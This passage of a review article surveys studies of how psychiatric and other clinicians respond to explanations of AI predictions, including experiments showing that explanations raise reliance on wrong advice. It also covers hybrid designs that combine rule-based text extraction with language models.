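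In a survey described in *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (2020), most of the mental health clinicians surveyed wanted to know which features had led the software to flag a patient, although only 68 of the 139 gave complete answers. Clinicians also seem to want the features to be ones they already use. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* quotes a clinician who would accept software that applied the criteria in the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, but would question a threshold set by the software itself: "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?"

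### How five Danish psychologists came to trust a model

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for a Danish online therapy service. Each psychologist thought aloud while using a prototype on four invented patients.

The prototype suggests whether to treat a patient for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It computes a weighted sum of the answers to each questionnaire. The weights are learned but cannot be negative, so the sums resemble the totals that psychologists already use. A logistic regression then combines these sums with facts such as the patient's previous diagnoses. To estimate uncertainty, the software repeats the prediction 100 times, leaving out a random 5% of its internal values each time. The screen shows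 the 100 results as a violin plot, a shape that is widest at the most common values. A short, wide shape means the results are close together, so the uncertainty is fairly low.

The psychologists often confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the plots correctly. They liked the familiar totals and the separate lists of factors for and against the suggested treatment. The explanation was most useful for a patient who feared bridges and heights but had low totals on every questionnaire. The software suggested a specific phobia, mainly because the patient had answered yes to a question about having one. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer and could immediately check it in the record.

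All five clinicians considered it a serious limitation that the software ignored what applicants had written in their own words. One said the free text is "where we get the most information". Another said that the scores could indicate a clear case of depression when the text showed that the clinic should turn the applicant down. They were also uneasy when the software gave weight to a demographic fact without explaining why it mattered. Most would let it send clear cases on to an interview if it checked for suicide risk, but they did not want it to make diagnoses or reject anyone.

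The psychologists' trust grew as the software's suggestions matched their own. One said, "I agree with it, or it agrees with me". Agreement is weak evidence that the software is right, because it learned from treatment choices made by psychologists at the same clinic. If they tend to overlook a condition, the software probably will too. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias. They also gave the psychologists no accuracy figures, and several psychologists said they would want evidence that the model was valid.

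The prototype is easy to follow partly because it leaves out the text. Kelly and colleagues plan to add the text by converting it and the questionnaire answers into a shared set of numerical features. This would give the psychologists what they missed most, but it could remove the readable totals they liked.

### Symptoms instead of single words

The developers of *CHiRPE* started from text and tried to make the explanation resemble a clinical summary. They had about 940 transcripts of a standard interview for psychosis risk, from 581 people aged 12 to 30 at 24 clinics. Their software works in four steps:

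1. It matches the interviewer's questions to 15 groups of symptoms, such as suspiciousness, and divides the transcript accordingly.
2. An LLM rewrites each part as a third-person summary.
3. A BERT-type model labels each summary as high-risk or healthy, and the majority decides the label for the whole transcript.
4. The software averages the SHAP scores of the words within each symptom group, and another LLM writes a short narrative with a quotation from the interview.

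Two of the BERT-type models reached 91% accuracy on transcripts they had not seen, compared with 84% when they read the transcripts without the first two steps. A program that flagged everyone would score about 84%, because 83.6% of all the transcripts came from people at high risk. The improvement is clearer in a third model, which correctly did not flag 81% of healthy people, up from 40%, while its recall fell only from 96% to 93%. Most of the gain came from dividing the transcript by symptom, so in this case a design that suited clinicians also improved accuracy. The labels record whether research staff considered a person at high risk, not whether the person later developed psychosis.

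Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and research assistants then rated seven ways of explaining a prediction, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable):

| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words coloured by SHAP score | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Narratives for several symptoms | 4.21 |
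| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one narrative | 4.32 |

The four formats with full sentences scored significantly higher than the two word-level displays, but did not differ significantly from one another. The ratings support describing symptoms in sentences, but are weaker evidence for adding the chart. In their comments, six participants asked for a graph combined with text, and four wanted shorter text. The questionnaire may have encouraged high ratings by describing the software's accuracy as "very exciting" and inviting participants to become clinical advisers on the paper. Only five people answered a second questionnaire, on whether each format fitted clinical reasoning.

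One participant asked whether the system had been given the full transcript or only a summary. The BERT-type model receives the summaries, so a sentence that the software presents as influential is an LLM's paraphrase of what the patient said. A second LLM writes the narrative, and an automatic check found that about one in 15 of the narrative's statements contradicted the source. Clinicians can check the quotation from the interview most easily. The experts rated how understandable the formats were but did not check whether they were correct.

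Clinicians can also prefer an explanation that is unconnected to the model's computation. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, a study from outside psychiatry, Hou and Wang (2025) showed 32 US clinicians, 25 of them nurses, explanations for a BERT-type model that reads intensive care admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Fifteen participants liked written reasons best, and 12 chose words highlighted by LIME. None chose highlights based on attention weights. Twenty-one complained that these highlights were irrelevant, and some pointed to words such as "of" and "with".

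Hou and Wang gave GPT-4 the note and the outcome predicted by a BERT-type model, and asked for three reasons for that outcome and three against. Because GPT-4 had not made the prediction, its answer could not show what the BERT-type model had relied on. Even so, 18 participants agreed that the reasons increased their confidence, though Hou and Wang had made sure that the examples contained no obvious mistakes. Some participants wanted supporting evidence, such as clinical protocols, and others said that highlights were better when time was short.

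More explanation also makes software harder to use. *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng, 2024) tested three versions of a screen on ten people, nine of them doctoral students, mostly in clinical psychology. Participants put more trust in the versions with more explanation but found them more complex. With only three or four people per version, one enthusiastic participant could have produced the difference in trust.

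### When two explanations disagree

SHAP, LIME and similar methods often highlight different words for the same prediction. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they thought of such conflicts. This study is also from outside psychiatry, and the software uses vital signs instead of text to warn staff up to eight hours before a patient's readings are likely to trigger the hospital's early warning system.

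Each participant saw two patients whose deterioration the software had predicted correctly. For each patient, two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind the prediction. For one patient, the first item on one list was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other list left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

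The conflicts did not trouble most participants, as long as the alert was right. They would examine the patient anyway, and one doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Participants also expected explanations to matter most for junior staff and while a tool was new. Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they did not observe whether interest in explanations fades with use.

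The study is a poor guide to how psychiatrists would react. Every alert the participants saw was correct, so nobody had to decide whether conflicting explanations meant a false alarm. An intensive care nurse can also measure a patient's blood pressure within a minute of an alert, while a psychiatrist who receives a warning about suicide in the next 90 days has no comparable measurement.

Clinicians may care more about an explanation when the software disagrees with them than when two explanations disagree with each other. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies outside psychiatry, reports that clinicians were frustrated when they could not find out why a program's diagnosis differed from theirs. Some of them still doubted that software should have to come with explanations, since they could not fully explain their own diagnoses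 either.

### Reasons or a record of accuracy

Fischer, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *AI for mental health*, conclude that mental health clinicians value prediction and monitoring above interpretability. They interviewed eight clinicians, mostly from one German hospital, and surveyed 45 others. Of those surveyed, 73% said it was very important for a prediction to cover suicidality. Only 16% said the same of a diagram of how a patient's symptoms are connected, which was the closest thing to an explanation among the details they rated. The reported results include no question on whether clinicians wanted to know why the software expected a suicide attempt, so the survey is weak evidence that they would accept predictions without reasons.

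The clinicians also thought that software needed to be about 80% accurate before they could trust it. For rare events, an accuracy figure means very little. In the US records that Shortreed and colleagues analysed, fewer than 0.1% of mental health visits were followed by suicide within 90 days, so a program that never raised an alert would have been more than 99.9% accurate. About 44% of those surveyed had no formal knowledge of AI, and Fischer and colleagues suggest that clinicians' expectations might change with training. A service asked for proof of accuracy would do better to report how many alerts are right and how many cases the software misses.

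No published study seems to have asked clinicians to choose between a rule-based system and a neural network for reading psychiatric text. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes a more direct test of the trade-off with the public, in which two juries of 18 citizens each chose between systems that offered more accuracy or more explanation. Accuracy was the choice of 86% for stroke and 92% for kidney transplants. The jurors gave explanation more weight in recruitment and especially in criminal justice. Detaining a psychiatric patient is both a medical decision and a loss of liberty, so it is hard to guess which the jurors would have chosen in that case.

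The closest study of clinicians is again from outside psychiatry. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, about software that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. The doctors compared the workings of an interpretable model with two post-hoc explanations of an opaque one, a SHAP chart and a small decision tree. They preferred the SHAP chart because it was simple. They were judging displays, though, and were not asked whether they would give up accuracy for a model they could check.

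These doctors liked the same type of chart that the experts on psychosis had rated worst, probably because each bar in the Pavia study stood for a clinical fact, such as age or respiratory failure, while each bar in the psychosis study stood for a single word taken out of its sentence. An n-gram model's table of weights also shows words out of context. A rule-based system that shows "suicidal thoughts: absent" beside the sentence it matched comes closer to what clinicians ask for.

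Clinicians who volunteer for these studies may be more open to AI than their colleagues. All ten doctors in Pavia already believed that AI could help them at work, and four of the five Danish psychologists used generative AI in their private lives. Bentley and colleagues invited some participants because of their interest in suicide prevention. Most of the studies also used prototypes and prepared cases, so participants did not face the time pressure that clinicians say would determine whether they read an explanation.

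What clinicians say about explanations may also differ from how they use them. The doctors in Pavia knew that some of the software's predictions were wrong, and half of the predictions they saw did not match the hospital's actual decisions. They still agreed with the software 86% of the time. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted about 72% of the wrong ones.

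## Experiments on trust and decisions when explanations are shown

The doctors in Pavia may have accepted wrong predictions because the explanations persuaded them, or because they would have reached the same conclusions on their own. Researchers can't tell which reason applies just by counting how often clinicians agree with the software. To find out, they can record what clinicians decide without the software, deliberately include some wrong advice, and show explanations in only some cases.

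### Trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

These experiments measure up to three outcomes. Trust is what people report, usually as a rating from 1 to 5. Accuracy is how well the final decisions match an expert answer or a known diagnosis. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinicians over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice.

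Clinicians' accuracy can rise even when they rely too much on software. Suppose software is right about 80 of 100 patients, a psychiatrist working alone is right about 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. Alone, the psychiatrist would be wrong about 24 of the 80 patients the software gets right, and right about 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. Accepting every suggestion would correct 24 mistakes and add 14 new ones, raising accuracy to 80%. If the psychiatrist accepted only the correct suggestions and otherwise kept their own judgement, accuracy would be 94%. An explanation helps if it lets the psychiatrist recognise some of the 20 wrong suggestions.

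Reported trust is a poor guide to decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to use the software, while 11 reported that clinicians' actions improved. Part of the gap may arise because fewer studies observed behaviour than measured trust.

### Antidepressant choices with right and wrong advice

The most informative experiment in psychiatry measured both trust-like ratings and decisions. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients with major depression. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). A clinician's accuracy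 score was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

Each clinician judged 17 scenarios. Five had no advice, and 12 had a recommendation that the clinician believed came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, with two correct ones for every wrong one. A wrong recommendation named a drug that the specialists had rated 0, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

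The researchers also varied the explanation. Some recommendations had none, and others had a placebo, a sentence stating only that the advice used the patient's diagnostic codes. A third format listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed, as a SHAP display does. The last gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, which clinicians could check against their own knowledge. Since no model existed, the experiment could test only how explanations affect the people who read them, not whether the explanations were faithful to a model.

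| Explanation shown | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| Average of the four | 0.384 | 0.299 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, although accepting every recommendation would have given them 0.667. Correct advice raised their score by 0.027, which was not statistically significant, and incorrect advice lowered it by 0.058, which was significant. Incorrect advice had about twice the effect but was half as common, so the two effects cancelled out. At these rates, the software would have to be right more than 68% of the time to improve clinicians' scores.

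No explanation format significantly improved the use of right advice. With wrong advice, only the list of facts lowered the score significantly below the clinicians' unaided level. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that a short, readable list encouraged clinicians to accept the advice while giving them little with which to question it. The evidence for this is weak, because the formats did not differ significantly from one another, and the 95% interval for the list (0.214 to 0.310) overlaps heavily with the one for no explanation (0.250 to 0.345). The experiment gives good reason to doubt that explanations protect clinicians from bad advice, but much less reason to think that they make bad advice more dangerous. The same caution applies to the rules of thumb, which had the best score with wrong advice.

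None of this showed in the clinicians' ratings. Their confidence in their choices was almost the same with right advice (3.65 out of 5), wrong advice (3.62) and no advice (3.67). They rated wrong advice as only slightly less helpful than right advice (3.40 against 3.52), and the explanation format made no significant difference to how helpful they found it. A hospital could not have identified the lowest-scoring format by asking clinicians which one they found helpful.

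Some of the participants may not have read the questions carefully. The researchers recruited them over two days in 2019, largely through social media, and gave each a $20 gift card. Their average unaided choice was worse than "fair", which is surprising for people with about ten years of prescribing experience. Clinicians who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning, a fifth of the sample, picked the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that experience with machine learning makes clinicians less willing to follow it, but picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Familiarity with machine learning also went with lower accuracy, higher confidence and higher ratings of the advice, as one would expect if these participants were answering carelessly.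 If they were, the experiment probably understates both the good and the harm that advice does to attentive clinicians.

The researchers also told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, so that nobody could learn how reliable the software was. In a clinic, staff would see the same program fail and might adjust how much they rely on it.

### Advice that came without reasons

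Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, measured how much advice alone can change a decision. They gave 420 US primary care physicians a written case and asked whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or, in another version, for an ADHD referral. The physicians then read a short or long description of an AI tool, saw its recommendation, and decided again. The table uses "treat" for both the prescription and the referral.

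| First opinion | Tool's advice | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | Treat | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| Treat | Do not treat | 21.6% | 26.5% |
| Treat | Treat | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Two thirds of the physicians who had first decided against treatment changed their minds when the tool recommended it. Some would probably have done so anyway, since 18% changed even when the tool agreed with them, but nearly half apparently switched because of the advice. Advice against treatment had much less effect. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians feel more exposed to blame if they refuse a treatment that software has recommended, which fits the fear of liability that clinicians in Boston expressed in focus groups.

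Only 27% of the physicians in the first row of the table said that they would have decided differently without the tool, although 67% had changed their decision. When the tool advised against treatment, physicians' accounts of its influence matched their behavior much more closely. Asking staff whether alerts influence them could therefore badly underestimate the effect of alerts that call for action. Software that reads notes for signs of suicidality produces mainly this kind of alert.

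Ryan and colleagues varied how much they told physicians about the tool, not whether physicians saw reasons for its advice. The longer description made no difference to physicians' decisions. The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment measured the advice's influence on decisions but not whether the physicians who switched were right to do so.

In a Canadian experiment, 83 psychiatrists and residents received four notes about an invented patient with depression, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Half the participants believed that AI had written the summaries and recommendations, and half believed that the patient's own psychiatrist had. Both groups received the same texts, some of which contained deliberate errors. Participants rated the summaries 3.07 out of 5 on average if they thought AI had written them and 3.48 if they thought the patient's psychiatrist had.

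Participants rated bad recommendations far below good ones (1.80 against 3.37), but bad summaries only somewhat below good ones (2.95 against 3.60). One of the bad summaries left out the side effects of the patient's medication and important stresses in her life. Every participant could read the full note, yet they were fairly lenient about the summary's omissions. However, the experiment did not vary explanations, and participants rated the material without making treatment decisions.

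Perfalk, Bernstorff and colleagues (2024) studied trust among patients in Denmark in *Receiving information on machine learning-based clinical decision support systems in psychiatric services*. They invited 5,800 people treated in the region whose records Hansen and colleagues had used to predict schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and 992 took part. One group read about how a machine-learning model can support a clinical decision, another read about ordinary clinical decisions, and a third read nothing. Trust in machine-learning decision support was 5 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second and 4 points higher than in the third, and distrust was 3 to 4 points lower.

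Patients received general information about the technology, not an explanation of any output. It raised their trust but gave them no way to judge whether a particular system deserved it. Only 17% of those invited took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than other patients.

Kelly and colleagues interviewed five Danish psychologists rather than running an experiment. All five saw the same explanations, so the study describes how their trust grew but cannot show whether it would have grown without the explanations.

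### A simple calculator against AI

*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) came close to comparing a tool that people can check with one that they cannot. In this survey, 1,185 US adults imagined receiving medical advice from a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator, or a doctor using AI. Participants were told that a risk calculator uses "simple math" and can easily show how it reaches its result, while AI cannot always explain its rules. Each participant saw six scenarios, with the source of the advice assigned at random. One scenario was about a psychiatric evaluation for a person at risk of depression.

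Participants ranked a doctor alone, a doctor with a calculator and a doctor with AI differently depending on whether they were asked about trust, willingness to follow advice, or preference. They trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds of trusting the doctor with AI were 0.59 times the odds of trusting the doctor with a calculator. Participants were nearly as willing to follow the doctor with AI as the doctor with a calculator (0.84 times the odds, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.99), and their willingness to follow the doctor alone did not differ significantly from their willingness to follow the doctor with a calculator. When asked to choose, the largest group preferred the doctor with a calculator.

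The survey modestly supports the view that patients like tools whose workings they can follow. But participants reacted to a description rather than a working tool, and the word "AI" may have put some of them off regardless of what the tool could explain. They were less willing to accept a psychiatric evaluation for depression than treatment for sepsis, whoever recommended it. The main analysis combined all six scenarios, so it does not show whether the calculator had the same advantage in depression.

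### How reasons change the weight of advice

To see what an explanation adds, researchers need to give the same advice with and without it. Khanna, Wang and colleagues did this in *AI Transparency Paradox* with 257 Chinese medical students in general medicine. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more money the more points they put on the correct diagnosis. For some students, the advice came with clinical reasons, such as "right lower quadrant pain" for appendicitis. GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases.

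Accuracy here means the probability that a student finally gave to the correct diagnosis:

| GPT-4o's advice | Without reasons | With reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

(The paper's abstract gives the differences as +4.3 and −4.6 points, but only the larger gain is consistent with the overall improvement of about 3 points that it also reports.)

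Wrong advice from GPT-4o did far more damage than the reasons given with it. Some students had put 79.9% on the correct diagnosis before seeing the wrong advice. That figure fell to 35.7% with advice alone and to 21.3% with advice and reasons. When the advice was right, the reasons most helped students who had started with the wrong diagnosis. Their figure for the correct diagnosis rose from 8.4% to 74.6% with advice alone and to 88.4% with advice and reasons.

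Khanna and colleagues also calculated how much students over-relied on the advice. If a student gives a diagnosis the probability p, and software with accuracy μ then recommends it, the student should move to

p × μ / (p × μ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ)/4)

The 4 is the number of other diagnoses, among which the formula spreads the software's errors evenly. For a student who started at 40%, advice that is 73% accurate justifies a move to about 88%. A student who moves to 95% is treating the software as if it were about 88% accurate. The researchers worked backwards in this way from each student's answers to the accuracy the student seemed to assume:

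| GPT-4o's advice | Accuracy assumed without reasons | Accuracy assumed with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students relied on the software too much even when it gave no reasons for its advice. They relied on wrong advice somewhat less than on right advice, which suggests that they had some ability to detect errors. Adding reasons increased their reliance by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong, so there is no sign that reasons helped them tell good advice from bad.

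Showing uncertainty did not help either. Half the students saw a single diagnosis and half saw probabilities for several. When the advice was wrong, reasons did more harm to students who saw probabilities (−6.6 points) than to those who saw one diagnosis (−3.1 points). The Danish psychologists had welcomed a display of uncertainty, but this result suggests that a persuasive reason can override it.

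The reasons helped overall in this experiment because GPT-4o was usually right. With a gain of 6.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.9 when it was wrong, they would do more good than harm as long as the advice was right at least 44% of the time. Newer LLMs would easily exceed that on such cases. Suicide prediction is different, because only about one in ten of the visits that Shortreed and colleagues' simple regression ranked as riskiest preceded an attempt. The comparison is rough, since a suicide alert indicates raised risk, not a diagnosis. But if reasons make clinicians more certain of every alert, they could do harm wherever most alerts are false.

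### Doctors and lay people reading the same kind of explanation

Training may make people harder to persuade. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, reports one experiment with members of the public and another with primary care physicians. The 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from software that was right about ten of them. Some saw only the software's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or plain-language reasons from GPT-4V, a separate model that can read images.

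The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw each kind of output:

| Shown with the prediction | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the software was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Since the software was right about five pictures in six, written reasons still produced the largest overall gain (7.7 points, against 4.8 for the confidence score alone).

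GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever the diagnostic software had predicted, as GPT-4 had done in Hou and Wang's study of intensive care notes. It seldom invented features. In one case the software mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake by pointing out the mole's asymmetry, which is a real warning sign but was not decisive here. Participants could see the asymmetry in the photograph but lacked the training to weigh it. Dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the software was right, participants gained more from poorly rated written reasons than from poorly rated heat maps or sets of similar pictures, so fluent language seems to have mattered more than content.

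The 153 physicians had a harder task: naming the condition in each photograph without a list of options. Working alone, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 points. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the gain was largest, at 25.8 points, when physicians saw the prediction alone. It was 17.7 points with written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reasons did make physicians surer when they were right and less sure when they were wrong.

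Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the software's errors. This is hard to judge because the physicians were initially right about only one photograph in nine, so wrong suggestions could not lower their accuracy much. A psychiatrist reading a note about a familiar patient is much more likely to start with the right answer and so has more accuracy to lose, as did the medical students who had begun with the correct diagnosis.

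In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu points out that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the easiest to mislead. That would make trainees and non-specialists the main concern in mental health, where primary care physicians provide much of the treatment.

Both groups also did worse on cases the software got wrong if they saw its prediction before forming their own opinion. Asking clinicians to decide first is an easy precaution, but not a reliable one. In the experiment by Ryan and colleagues, all the physicians gave an opinion before they saw the advice, yet two thirds of those who had opposed treatment then followed the advice.

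### Why the reviews report mixed results

Results outside psychiatry vary as widely as these experiments suggest. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 health professionals as participants. Thirteen of them tested whether explanations affected performance, and ten tested whether they affected trust or similar attitudes:

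| Outcome | Better or higher | No effect | Worse or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust and similar attitudes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations should reduce trust when the advice is wrong, and in two of the studies they did. In three others, they made participants more likely to accept wrong advice. According to the review, researchers should stop trying to raise trust and should test whether it is appropriate, by measuring attitudes, decisions and performance together. Only five of the 45 studies had measured all three.

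Kelly and colleagues cite a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues that also found mixed effects on clinicians' trust. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations could raise trust, while confusing or laborious ones had no effect or lowered it. This fits what clinicians say they want, but it doesn't show whether they trusted the right advice.

The effect depends partly on the type of explanation. In studies that compared the two, explaining a decision about one patient had more effect than explaining how a model works in general. That may be why the longer description of the tool in the experiment by Ryan and colleagues changed nothing, and why general information shifted Danish patients' responses by only a few points.

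Experience also accounts for some of the variation in results. Specialists tended to trust software less and, in two studies, were less likely to follow its mistakes. They also had less to gain from it because their own judgement was better. The Canadian experiment found little sign that more experienced psychiatrists were better at recognising errors, but most of its participants were residents, so it could not test this well.

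### Comparisons that are still missing

None of the experiments in mental health took place in live care. Clinicians judged invented patients, usually for a small payment, with no patients waiting and no prospect of an inquest. Live experiments are also rare in the rest of medicine. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, two took place in real clinical settings, one followed clinicians over time, and one included mental health professionals. The opioid screening trial in Wisconsin took place in a working hospital, but it compared care with and without the software and did not test the effect of showing reasons with alerts.

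There also seems to be no published experiment that compares an interpretable text model with a transformer that has added explanations. Reviews would probably miss one, because Jackson and colleagues excluded software that only follows explicitly programmed rules. In the closest substitutes, Jacobs and colleagues showed clinicians rules of thumb that came from experts rather than a model, and Rossi and colleagues described a risk calculator to the public.

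None of the experiments tested extraction either. People had to judge a diagnosis, a risk or a treatment, and the reasons could only make the advice more or less convincing. A clinician can check an extracted finding, such as the brother's overdose, against the note, so showing the matched sentence might reduce over-reliance where the reasons in these experiments did not. But a clinician who has come to trust the software might stop reading the sentences.

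In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had radiologists review cases either without an LLM or with one of three kinds of LLM output, including a diagnosis alone. A psychiatric study could use this design, giving clinicians the same notes with no software, with the phrases matched by a rule-based system, with a transformer's labels alone, or with those labels and highlighted words. The notes would have to include some that each system got wrong, including some where it missed something.

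Researchers cannot plant errors in live care, but they can study the errors the software already makes. A hospital could randomly choose which alerts show reasons, then have specialists review the cases later without knowing which alerts had shown them. Comparing how often staff acted on false alerts with and without reasons would measure over-reliance directly.

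## Systems that combine checkable rules with language models

Developers do not have to choose between a readable system and a neural network, because one system can contain both. The Maudsley's TextHunter feeds the findings of ConText's rules into a trained classifier, and the Boston team got its best results by adding labels found by rules to an LLM's. In both cases nobody can fully follow the learned part. Other designs use the opaque part only while building the system, or put it where a person can check what it produced:

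| Design | What a clinician can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rules label the training notes and a neural network learns from them | The rules, and the labels they gave | How the network judges a new note |
| An LLM helps to build an n-gram model or a word list | Every weight or pattern, and how they produce the answer | Why the LLM favoured those weights or patterns |
| A neural network fills in named features and a simple model adds them up | Each feature against the note, and the sum | How the network recognised each feature |
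| An LLM quotes a passage for each label | Whether the passage is in the note and supports the label | Whether the LLM relied on it, and what it overlooked |

### Rules that label the training notes

Weak supervision addresses the shortage of labelled notes by using a rule-based system to label them, accepting that some labels will be wrong. Cusick and colleagues tried this at Weill Cornell in 2021, before they exchanged rules with the London team. Their rules labelled 17,978 notes for current suicidal ideation, and they used these notes to develop a convolutional neural network.

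The test set was the 837 notes that the team later used in the exchange with London. Two researchers had labelled them by hand and found current suicidality in 134. The later paper gives the rules' scores, and *Identifying suicide documentation in clinical notes through zero-shot learning* reports the network's. The last two columns are estimates from these scores:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cases found (of 134) | False alarms |
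|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.79 | about 117 | about 45 |
| Network trained on the rules' labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | about 111 | about 26 |

The network raised fewer false alarms than the rules that had labelled its training notes, but it missed about six more cases. A network can be more accurate than the labels it learns from because many of the rules' mistakes are inconsistent. If the rules wrongly flag a few notes that otherwise read like hundreds of unflagged ones, the network tends to learn not to flag any of them. It cannot learn to correct a mistake that the rules make every time. The gain in F1 could also be partly luck, since there were only 134 cases.

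Every test note contained "suicidal", "suicide", "suicidality" or "SI", the only terms the rules look for, so the test could not measure whether the network had learned to recognise other wordings. Clinicians' notes in London also contained phrases such as "end his life". The New York rules missed 1,119 notes there, 529 of them because their list of terms lacked such phrases.

A clinician who reads the rules can see how the training notes got their labels, but not why the network flagged a particular patient. The team chose to share the rules with London instead of the network. They wanted a system that needed little computing power or expertise, and that another hospital could correct once it had found the common errors. They did not test a transformer, so it is unclear how much accuracy they gave up by choosing the rules.

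### N-gram models and word lists built with an LLM

Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with Large Language Models during Training*, use a language model to supply the weights that an n-gram model cannot learn for rare phrases such as "brother took an overdose". The language model turns each n-gram g into a vector v(g), separately from the rest of the text. Training then learns one multiplier θ for each position in the vector, and the weight of the n-gram is

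w(g) = θ₁v₁(g) + θ₂v₂(g) + …

Phrases with similar vectors get similar weights, so "brother overdosed" would get roughly the same weight as "brother took an overdose" even if the first phrase never appeared in the training notes. Once training ends, the developers can calculate the weight of every n-gram, store the weights in a table and stop using the language model. The result is an ordinary n-gram model, and a clinician can check its sum line by line.

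Singh and colleagues found that this beat n-gram models built without such help, but they tested it on texts such as film reviews, not psychiatric notes. The model also still adds up separate scores for each n-gram, so it can link "brother" to "overdose" only when both fall within one n-gram. It would miss the link in "Brother visited on Sunday. He told her about his overdose."

An LLM can also propose entries for a rule-based system's word list, which a person then reads and accepts or rejects. The errors in the exchange between New York and London show what this could repair. An LLM asked how American clinicians abbreviate suicidal ideation would very probably suggest "SI", the main gap in the London list. The 177 false alarms that the London rules raised in New York were more varied:

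| Cause of the false alarm | Notes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form entry | 63 | "Suicidal ideation: denies" |
| Past suicidality | 45 | An earlier attempt, with its date |
| Conditional or general remark | 30 | Advice about the children of depressed mothers |
| Someone other than the patient | 23 | "Brother (committed suicide)" |
| Negation phrase not on the list | 16 | "Negative for suicidal ideation" |

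Longer lists would deal with the last two rows. The form entries need a rule that looks for "denies" after the term. The 45 past mentions reflect the hospitals' different definitions, which an LLM cannot settle for them. An LLM may also not know local terms such as the Colombian hospital's "TECAR" for electroconvulsive therapy, so staff would still have to test the list on their own notes. But the finished list is as easy to inspect as one a person wrote, and the LLM needs no access to patient records.

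### Named features and a simple sum

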